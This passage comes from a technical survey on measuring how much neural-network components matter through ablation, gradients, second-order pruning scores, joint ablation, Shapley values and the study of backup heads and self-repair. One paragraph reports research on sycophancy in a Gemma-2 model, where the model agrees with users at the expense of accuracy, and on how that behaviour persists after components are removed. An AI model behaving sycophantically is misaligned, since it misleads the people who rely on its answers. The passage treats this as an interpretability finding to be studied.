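and the component's importance is the average loss that remains with $a^*$ in place. No constant carries information about the input, so deletion is complete whichever constant one chooses. Zero, mean and resampling ablation also use values that are independent of the input. Each therefore has an average loss equal to $\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a), M(x))$ for some constant $a$, or to an average of this quantity over several constants. Neither can be lower than the minimum, so Li and Janson attribute any excess over it to spoofing. In practice they find $a^*$ approximately, starting from the mean and improving it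 by gradient descent.

The loss in this formula compares the ablated network's predictions with the original network's, not with the actual next words, so any change in them counts as damage. Even a head like the four whose removal improved translations would get a positive score.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They treated counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion and checked how closely each method's ranking of heads and MLP blocks matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

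| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's score as a share of this method's, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The choice of replacement value also changes how components rank, and zero ablation agrees least with the counterfactual standard. That standard is not a ground truth, so a correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods agree but does not prove that either is right.

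Optimal constants also separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply when Li and Janson searched for where the larger GPT-2-XL retrieves facts. The usual method corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restores the original output of a few layers at a time. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With an optimal constant instead of noise, one group of five layers recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups in the middle of the network fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

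They acknowledge that they lack an entirely precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is the correct one. Optimal ablation can also activate mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

The right replacement value therefore depends on the question. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a head, so it measures the resulting change in loss. An engineer could instead replace the head with the optimal constant, added to the pruned network as a fixed bias, and the optimal ablation score would then measure the change in loss for that network. Mean or optimal ablation is better than zero ablation for measuring how much a network relies on the information in a head it still has.

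### The test data and the measure of damage

Ablation importance is the change in average loss over the test text when a component is removed, so a head that matters only for a rare behaviour ranks near the bottom.

The ranking of components can differ even between common kinds of input. In the digit network, ablating one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest effect on the digit 1. Ablating another lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise found that most units in its image classifiers contributed to a subset of classes more than to all of them.

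Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on a second dataset with a different kind of text. Across the two datasets, the effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Huang's correlation was much higher, at 0.974, but it compared two samples of the same artificial task, which tests only sampling error.

Accuracy is a poor measure of damage when it is near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples, so accuracy could not show further damage on arithmetic and could miss a large loss of confidence on copying. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, in two combinations of model and task, ablating a circuit narrowed the right answer's lead over its rival, but the model still chose the right answer about as often.

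Researchers usually measure that lead in logits, the scores a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Logits can reveal effects that barely show in the loss. In one ablation of heads in Pythia 1B, a small open language model, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the loss moved by 1.95 standard deviations while the right token's logit moved by 52.5. The paper recommends treating loss as a lower limit on the effect. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit does not necessarily mean damage. Measuring the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one avoids this problem, if the auditor knows which wrong answer to use.

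A layer's score also depends on whether the model is tested on choosing an answer or writing one. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Tests based on the probabilities of given answers substantially underestimated how much removing layers damaged the models' written answers.

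A component with a large effect on one task may not be specific to that task. Huang's top five heads seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, but random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference in about 8% of draws, and in 27% when Huang repeated the test with more examples. An auditor looking for the heads behind a particular behaviour needs to compare them with randomly chosen heads and test both on a second task.

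### Estimating importance from gradients

Measuring every component separately takes a lot of compute. Testing each head in a model with 1,024 heads takes 1,024 passes through the test text, and the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each. Many pruning methods therefore estimate the effect of removal from derivatives of the loss. One forward and one backward pass can compute these derivatives for all components at once.

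Michel and colleagues multiply the output of each head by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 when the head is absent. If the loss were a straight line between these two values, its slope at 1 would give the full effect of removal:

$$L(\xi_h = 0) - L(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}.$$

Their score takes the absolute value of this slope on each example before averaging. By the chain rule, the slope equals the product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output:

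$$I_h^{\text{grad}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|a_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_h(x)}\right|.$$

They found the absolute value crucial because positive and negative slopes on different examples would otherwise cancel. In a fully trained network, the slopes cancel completely. Changing $\xi_h$ slightly has the same effect as scaling the head's output weights, and at a minimum of the training loss, no small change in the weights alters the average loss to first order. The average slope on the training data is therefore zero for every head, however much the network depends on it.

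Taking the absolute value also changes what the score measures. Suppose removing a head would raise the loss by 0.4 nats on half the examples and lower it by 0.4 on the other half. Its ablation importance is zero, but its gradient score would be 0.4 even if every per-example estimate were perfect. The gradient score reflects how strongly a head affects predictions, whether it helps or harms them. An auditor may well prefer this, because a head that strongly affects many answers deserves attention even if its effects cancel out on average.

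When Michel and colleagues pruned heads in order of this score, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, without noticeable harm. Ordering heads by this estimate worked better than ordering them by the measured effect of removing each head alone. One likely reason is that they measured those effects in BLEU and accuracy, and most heads changed these too little to be ranked reliably. The best order for removing many heads together may also differ from the order of their separate effects.

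A gradient describes only small changes, and removing a head is a large one. For this reason, *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) includes a second-order term in its limit on the rise in loss. It also points out that heads with very different attention patterns can have similar scores. Gradient scores can also miss components that have backups. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods and found that their scores for the same example had a mean correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' selections of heads and blocks for the same task shared 23% of their combined members, while one method's selections for two different tasks shared 56%. An auditor who uses such a score should check the highest-scoring components, and a sample of the low-scoring ones, by ablating them.

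### Optimal Brain Damage

If the average slope at the end of training is zero, the cost of a small change must come from the curvature of the loss. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built an early pruning method on this idea at Bell Laboratories. For changes $\delta u_i$ in the weights $u_i$, the change in the training error $E$ is

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \text{higher-order terms},$$

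where $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$ and $h_{ij}$ are its second derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions. Training has reached a minimum, so the first sum is zero. The cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, which eliminates the terms in $h_{ij}$ for different weights. And the error is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which leaves

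$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2,$$

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 has a score of 1.0, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 has a score of 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, and Optimal Brain Damage would delete the second.

Wanda's score follows from the same formula if $E$ is the squared error in the output of a single linear layer. The curvature for weight $W_{ij}$ is then $2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, so half the curvature times the squared weight is $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, the square of Wanda's score. Wanda leaves out the $h_{ij}$ term, which is the interaction between two deletions.

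Le Cun and colleagues tested their predictions on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the scores matched the actual rise in error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or roughly 30%. Beyond that, the higher-order terms and the interactions between weights became too large to leave out. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* later introduced a method that drops the assumption that deletions don't interact.

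The scores use the training error, which can differ greatly from held-out measures. Le Cun and colleagues, guided by these scores, removed an entire layer from an earlier digit-recognition network. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data but only by 50% on new data, and the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Whether the layer was important depends on which of these three measures one uses.

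### Sufficient but not necessary

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, not whether it is sufficient. Activation patching tests sufficiency. It runs the network on one input, replaces a component's output with the output it had on another input, and checks whether the network's answer changes to match its answer on that other input.

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that the two tests can disagree completely, even if no component adjusts when another is removed. His proof uses a simplified network in which each component adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. For example, the network might have three heads and a constant of 0.5. On input A each head contributes +1, so the score is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and the answer is "yes". On input B each head contributes −0.5, so the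 score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and the answer is "no".

When the network runs on B, patching in any one head's output from A raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, and changes the answer to "yes". Removing any one head raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Patching any single head is therefore sufficient to change the answer, even though no single head is necessary to keep it. Patching measures the difference between a head's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them, and neither quantity limits the other.

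Measuring the loss would show some of the effect of removing a head even when the answer doesn't change. If the score is the log-odds of "yes", removing one head raises the loss on B from 0.31 to 0.47 nats. But all three heads receive the same modest importance of 0.16 nats, which doesn't indicate that any one of them can reverse the answer.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up a value in a list. Each query gave either the right key or a stand-in that the model first had to translate, and a marker indicated which. Patching the output of the first MLP block between the two kinds of query changed the answer in 85% of cases. With the directions responsible for this removed from the block's weights, the model still answered 57% of the affected kind of query correctly. In almost all the errors, it treated the stand-in as the key itself, so the ablation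 had damaged the translation step and left the lookup intact.

The simplified model is less accurate when components interact. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, and so changes what that block adds. Across 39 ablations in five trained networks, the larger this interaction was, the less the simplified model's predictions agreed with the actual answers (a correlation of −0.83). The proof still shows that a component with a low ablation score may be able to trigger a behaviour. Patching is the more direct test for an auditor who wants to know what a component could make the network do.

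## Testing whether other components cover for the one removed

Redundant components and components that do nothing can both have an ablation importance near zero, so a ranking by single ablations can put both at the bottom. An auditor has to remove more than one component at once to tell them apart.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0 nats as long as head A or head B is present, and 3.0 nats when both are missing. Removing either head alone leaves the loss at 2.0, so each has an ablation importance of 0. Removing both raises the loss by 1.0. With $I_S$ for the rise in loss when a set $S$ is ablated, the interaction term is the part of the joint damage that the separate scores leave out:

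$$J_{AB} = I_{AB} - I_A - I_B = 1.0 - 0 - 0 = 1.0.$$

When the interaction term is zero, the separate scores add up to the loss increase from removing both components. The term can also be negative. If head C finds a name in the text and head D copies it to the output, removing either head raises the loss by 1.0 nat, and removing both still raises it by only 1.0. The interaction term is then −1.0, because the separate scores count the same increase twice.

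When B covers for A, the loss figures for the two don't show whether B supplied the same information all along (redundancy) or does something different once A is gone (compensation).

Behaviours that auditors care about can also survive a removal in this way. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in a Gemma-2 model. Adding eight directions to the residual stream reproduced 98% of the shift towards one flattering style. Removing such directions when the model was already flattering had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

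### Joint ablation

The direct test is to ablate several components at once and compare the rise in loss with the sum of the rises from ablating each one alone. Choosing which components to ablate together is hard. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and if any one of four heads is enough for a job, the loss stays flat until all four are gone. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) note in *Frivolous Units* that finding the largest set of units that can be removed while keeping a given share of a network's answers is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always works. The researchers removed random sets instead.

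Similar activity doesn't reliably show that one component can cover for another. Casper and colleagues prove that a unit can duplicate another's signal and still be impossible to remove without harming the output. For example, two neurons might always have the same activity but have output weights of 5 and −4. Together they act like one neuron with a weight of 1. Removing the first leaves a weight of −4 and removing the second leaves a weight of 5, either of which could wreck the output.

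The weights can suggest which groups to test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how closely the directions one component writes to the residual stream match the directions another reads, and uses this to sort heads into communities. One community included all five known induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ablating the whole community reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. Removing a larger group tends to do more damage whatever the group contains, so an auditor should compare any such result with the effect of ablating random groups of the same size.

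### Overrated heads in a small transformer

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared single ablations, joint ablations and gradients in transformers small enough to test completely. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP block per layer, for a total of 20 components. The models learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers. Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven numbers and counted an answer as correct only if the entire list was right.

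Ye ranked each model's components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and again by the fall in accuracy under mean ablation. On reversal, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 across nine trained models. On sorting, the average across ten models was only 0.27, and in one model the correlation was −0.18. In the sorting models, the gradient score tended to rank heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. Gradients were also about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, regardless of what the heads there did. This score is cruder than the one Michel and colleagues used, which also accounts for the head's output, so the poor result on sorting may not apply to theirs.

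Ye called a component overrated if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye reports that the joint damage is 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure divides the joint drop by the average drop from one component, when it should be divided by the sum of the separate drops. Ye does not state how many components each joint ablation removed, but counts 35 overrated heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model. The separate drops for that many heads would add up to about 11 points, so the joint drop is about four times the sum, or less if the groups also included MLP blocks.

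The models also differed widely. In one, removing a single overrated component slightly improved accuracy, but removing them all together eliminated all 73 points. In another, removing one lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on average, and removing them all together lowered it by 14.0, less than twice as much.

Pruning components that each look dispensable can still do serious damage. When Ye ablated just the two most overrated components in each sorting model, which had looked dispensable one at a time, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated ones.

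### Answers that no single head can change

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues found a similar gap between single and joint ablation in models that answer questions about images (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026). They showed each model recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object usually is. They used activation patching to identify heads that helped the model answer from memory ("red") instead of from the picture ("blue"). They then zeroed these heads, one at a time and all together, in cases that the intact model had answered correctly.

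In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing all 21 heads switched the answer to the colour shown in the picture in 68.4% of cases. Of those changes, 85.5% required zeroing more than one head. In PaliGemma 3B, zeroing all eight heads changed 95.9% of answers, and only 35.3% of those changes required more than one. Zeroing a single PaliGemma head changed 58.7% of all answers, whereas zeroing the strongest head in Qwen-VL 7B changed 9.4%.

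These percentages don't show that the heads were backups for one another. Even where the effect was spread over many heads, zeroing a single head reduced the remembered colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Each head was already making a small contribution, and the answer changed only once enough heads had been zeroed.

Ye's whole-list accuracy has the same kind of threshold. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 2.0 logits, and two heads contribute 1.2 logits each. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.8 and the answer stays right, while removing both gives −0.4 and the answer changes. Judged by accuracy, this looks like the case of heads A and B, although neither head here covers for the other. Measuring the loss does not fully solve the problem, because removing both heads still raises it by about 0.3 nats more than the sum of the rises from removing each alone. The contributions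 do add up in logits, so an auditor who finds a large interaction in the loss or accuracy should check whether it remains in the logit difference.

### Scoring again after each removal

Another test is to score every component, remove the lowest-scoring one, and score the rest again on the smaller network. A and B both start at 0. Once A is removed, B's score rises to 1.0, so the procedure keeps B. Someone pruning from a single list of scores might have deleted both.

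Removing $k$ of $n$ components in this way takes nearly $kn$ ablation runs instead of $n$. It can also be slow to reveal that components cover for each other. If any one of three heads is enough, the remaining two still score 0 after the first is removed, and the last head gets a high score only once the other two are gone.

The order of removal also affects the result. If the procedure had removed B first, A would have ended with the score of 1.0. A high final score therefore means the remaining network relies on the component, but does not show that the component mattered more than those removed earlier.

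### Searching for backups

If an auditor already knows the main components behind a behaviour, it is quicker to remove those and see which others become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They tried it mainly on the task that Li and Janson used, in which GPT-2 small chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

Earlier research found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. Removing all three name movers lowers the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

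For a main set $S$ and a candidate $u$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

$\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact network, and $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ after $S$ has been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. The subtraction matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup. With loss as the measure instead, B's score would be 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 when $S$ contains only A.

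Gong and colleagues prove that scores taken only on the intact network can completely fail to identify components that take over when others are removed. They construct two components, one that takes over after $S$ is removed and one that never does anything. Both have the same activity, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone, so any score based on those three measurements must give them the same value.

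On GPT-2 small, they measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Their score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network and 0.758 for the size of each head's effect after the removal, without the subtraction. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, their score dropped to 0.40. The search therefore finds backups for one particular set of heads, and an auditor who starts with the wrong set will probably miss them.

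A further check can distinguish components that compensate for a removal from spare copies that behave the same with or without it. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The right name's lead fell by another 0.57 logits, so the change in the backups' behaviour had been offsetting part of the damage. If the backups had been spare copies, freezing them would have made no difference, though removing them would have.

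The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. The ranking agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests covering several kinds of head, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123. Gong and colleagues also used the score to choose extra induction heads in eight other models. The chosen heads did better than random choices in all eight models, but better than each model's next most obvious induction heads in only five.

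### Shapley values and the cost of each test

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint damage among the components. They average each component's effect over every order in which one could remove them all:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,I_{P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}} - I_{P_i^{\pi}}\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ is an order of removal and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set already gone when it is component $i$'s turn. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the same formula for dividing credit among the inputs to a classifier. For A and B there are two orders. Removing A first costs 0, and removing it second costs 1.0, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, and the two values add up to the joint damage.

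Calculating exact Shapley values requires the loss for every possible set of components. That is about a million sets for 20 components and more than $10^{308}$ for 1,024 heads, so large models require sampling random orders or approximating. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores heads for pruning with an approximation that adds half of a head's interaction with each other head to the head's own term. It calculates these terms from the entropy of attention patterns instead of from the loss. With loss, the same formula gives A a value of 0 + ½ × 1.0 = 0.5, which is exact. But if any one of three heads is enough, removing one or two of them does no damage, so every single and pairwise term is zero. The approximation then gives each head 0, although its true Shapley value is a third of the damage from removing all three.

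Even an exact Shapley value can be misread. Removing A doesn't raise the loss now but would raise it by 1.0 if B were already gone, and A's Shapley value of 0.5 matches neither effect. Shapley values can also hide an important group of components because they split the credit among its members. If any one of ten heads can maintain a behaviour that lowers the loss by 1.0 nat, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a head that lowers the loss by 0.2 on its own.

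Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in 180 seconds, using one GPU. At that speed, the tests would take roughly this long.

| Test on 1,024 heads | Ablation runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| Backup search for one main set | about 2,050 | 6 minutes |
| Removing 100 heads, scoring again each time | 97,450 | 4.8 hours |
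| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 102,400 | 5 hours |
| Every pair | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| Every triple | 178 million | 1 year |

Forty-eight prompts may be enough for one narrow behaviour. Measuring small changes in the loss on general text takes far more prompts, and every running time in the table grows in proportion. The backup search takes little enough compute to repeat for several main sets, especially since the scores from the intact network can be reused. An auditor can then use joint ablation to test the heads that the search finds.

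### How compensation works

Compensation also occurs in larger models and for whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the predicted token, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

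When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause. They warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect, and suggest that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation.

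*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect when removing single heads from several model families, using general text. It defines self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change expected from losing the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount for a given head varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes removing the head improved the prediction.

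Part of it comes from a rescaling step called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model calculates the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. With $S$ for the divisor before the removal and $S'$ for the divisor after it, the change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

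if no later component responds, where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half the loss. No component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication.

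Another part of the compensation comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.0. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often offset a tenth or more of one head's direct effect, but the neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in a smaller model, any given neuron ranked in the top ten by offset on at most 16% of the tokens examined.

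Rushing and Nanda still consider ablation useful for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually incomplete, so the most important ones tend to stand out even when their scores are too low. Components near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

### Compensation as a standing opposition

Anti-erasure suggests that some apparent backups don't switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains apparent backups in general. In their account, certain components always oppose the main signal, and researchers running an ablation study mistake the loss of that opposition for help.

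They tested four chat models on whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the stated fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half the signal that determined the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their activity gradually. If a neuron's activity is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = \tfrac12\,(a(x)+a(x'))$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the activity to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

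$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement.

Standard ablations also correspond to doses, but the researcher doesn't choose them. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal. Zero ablation doesn't remove the information in either case. Mean ablation would give a dose of 0 if the neuron's average activity were 2, but the average is rarely the exact midpoint of every pair.

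They then measured how much other neurons and directions later in the network contributed to the right answer at each dose. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution $E_r$ of a direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight because it opposes the core signal, and one with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on. For example, a counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 in the intact network, which works against the right answer, and +0.2 when the core signal is removed. Someone who measured only these two points could conclude that a backup had become active, although the direction followed the same rule in both cases.

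Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

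These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the directions tested, but weaker evidence that the relationship is exactly linear. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve could fit them too. As Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, the backup heads' response also grew gradually.

The account has not been tested widely enough to show that it explains all compensation. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below the roughly 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda. The two experiments differ, though,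 because giving a neuron its opposite value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

Whichever explanation is right, a single ablation can understate a component's importance. The explanation does affect what an auditor should conclude about the component that covers for it. A counterweight pushes the other way in the intact network, so it is not a spare copy. An auditor could also look for counterweights without deleting anything, by slightly varying the main signal. The weights offer some guidance too, since directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core neuron wrote tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

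### What carries over to pruned networks

All the experiments in this section used dense networks. The definitions and tests apply equally to pruned networks, where LayerNorm rescales the residual stream in the same way. When pruning deletes a head, any rescaling that results becomes part of how the pruned network normally works.

If structured pruning removed a set $S$ of heads and left all other weights unchanged, the pruned network is exactly the dense network with $S$ ablated. For a remaining head $u$, its ablation importance in the pruned network is therefore

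$$I_{u\mid S} = I_{S\cup\{u\}} - I_S = I_u + \text{all interactions between } u \text{ and the removed heads}.$$

Gong and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for changes in logits, and the same algebra works for loss. An auditor who still has the dense network can use this identity by ablating each surviving head once in the dense network and once in the pruned one, on the same text, and comparing the scores. The heads whose scores rose most are the ones the network relies on more after pruning. For 1,024 heads, this takes about as much compute as one backup search.

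The comparison is harder to interpret for other kinds of pruning. Unstructured pruning may remove some weights from every head, so a head's score can rise because its backup has become weaker or because the head itself has changed. Recovery training causes the same problem because it also changes the surviving weights.

The rates of compensation found in dense models may not hold in pruned ones. Pruning by single-ablation scores tends to delete spare copies, since they score near zero. The remaining network may then have fewer backups, which would make its single-ablation scores more accurate than the dense network's. But pruning can leave several copies of the same function, and those copies will still score near zero. An auditor should therefore run at least one joint ablation on low-scoring heads in the pruned network before concluding that they don't matter.

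## What retraining and lottery tickets do to importance

After recovery training, the surviving weights may do work that the removed parts used to do, so a recovered loss does not show that those parts did little in the dense network.

*Small LLMs* (2026), which compares pruning with training small models from scratch, has an extreme example of recovery. One model pruned by 50% had a perplexity of 24,687 on web text straight after pruning, which made it practically useless. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, a quarter of the 200 billion used to train the original, its perplexity and accuracy were comparable to those of models pruned by other methods. Whether the removed channels seem indispensable therefore depends on whether the loss is measured before or after retraining.

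Ablation importance, $I_i$, is the cost of removing a component $i$ before any retraining. The cost after retraining is

$$R_i = L(M^{*}_{\setminus i}) - L(M),$$

where $M^{*}_{\setminus i}$ is the network without $i$ after its other weights have trained to make up for the loss. $R_i$ can be far smaller than $I_i$.

### The cost of a removal once the other weights readjust

Optimal Brain Damage estimates how much deleting a weight raises the training error if every other weight stays fixed. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which calculates the increase when the other weights are adjusted to keep it as small as possible.

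They too assume that training has reached a minimum and that the error is close to quadratic there. Let the vector $\delta w$ hold the changes in all the weights, and let the matrix $H$ hold the second derivatives $h_{ij}$. The error then rises by $\tfrac12\,\delta w^{\top}H\,\delta w$. Deleting weight $q$ fixes one entry, $\delta w_q = -w_q$, and leaves the others free. To find the values that raise the error least, one adds the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and minimises

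$$\tfrac12\,\delta w^{\top}H\,\delta w + \lambda\,(\delta w_q + w_q).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, where $e_q$ has a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then requires $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so the readjustment and its cost are

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad C_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

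If $H$ has no off-diagonal entries, no other weight moves and $C_q$ equals the Optimal Brain Damage score.

Take two weights, both equal to 1, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the curvature for a neuron that adds two inputs of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, if the error is half the mean squared error. Deleting the first weight raises the error by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 if the second stays at 1. But the second input carries most of the same signal, so a larger weight on it can replace most of what is missing. Here $[H^{-1}]_{11} = 1/0.19$, so moving the second weight from 1 to 1.9 reduces the increase to 0.19/2 = 0.095.

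| Removal | Cost if the survivor stays at 1 | Cost if the survivor readjusts to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Then the second | 1.4 | 1.805 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.9 |

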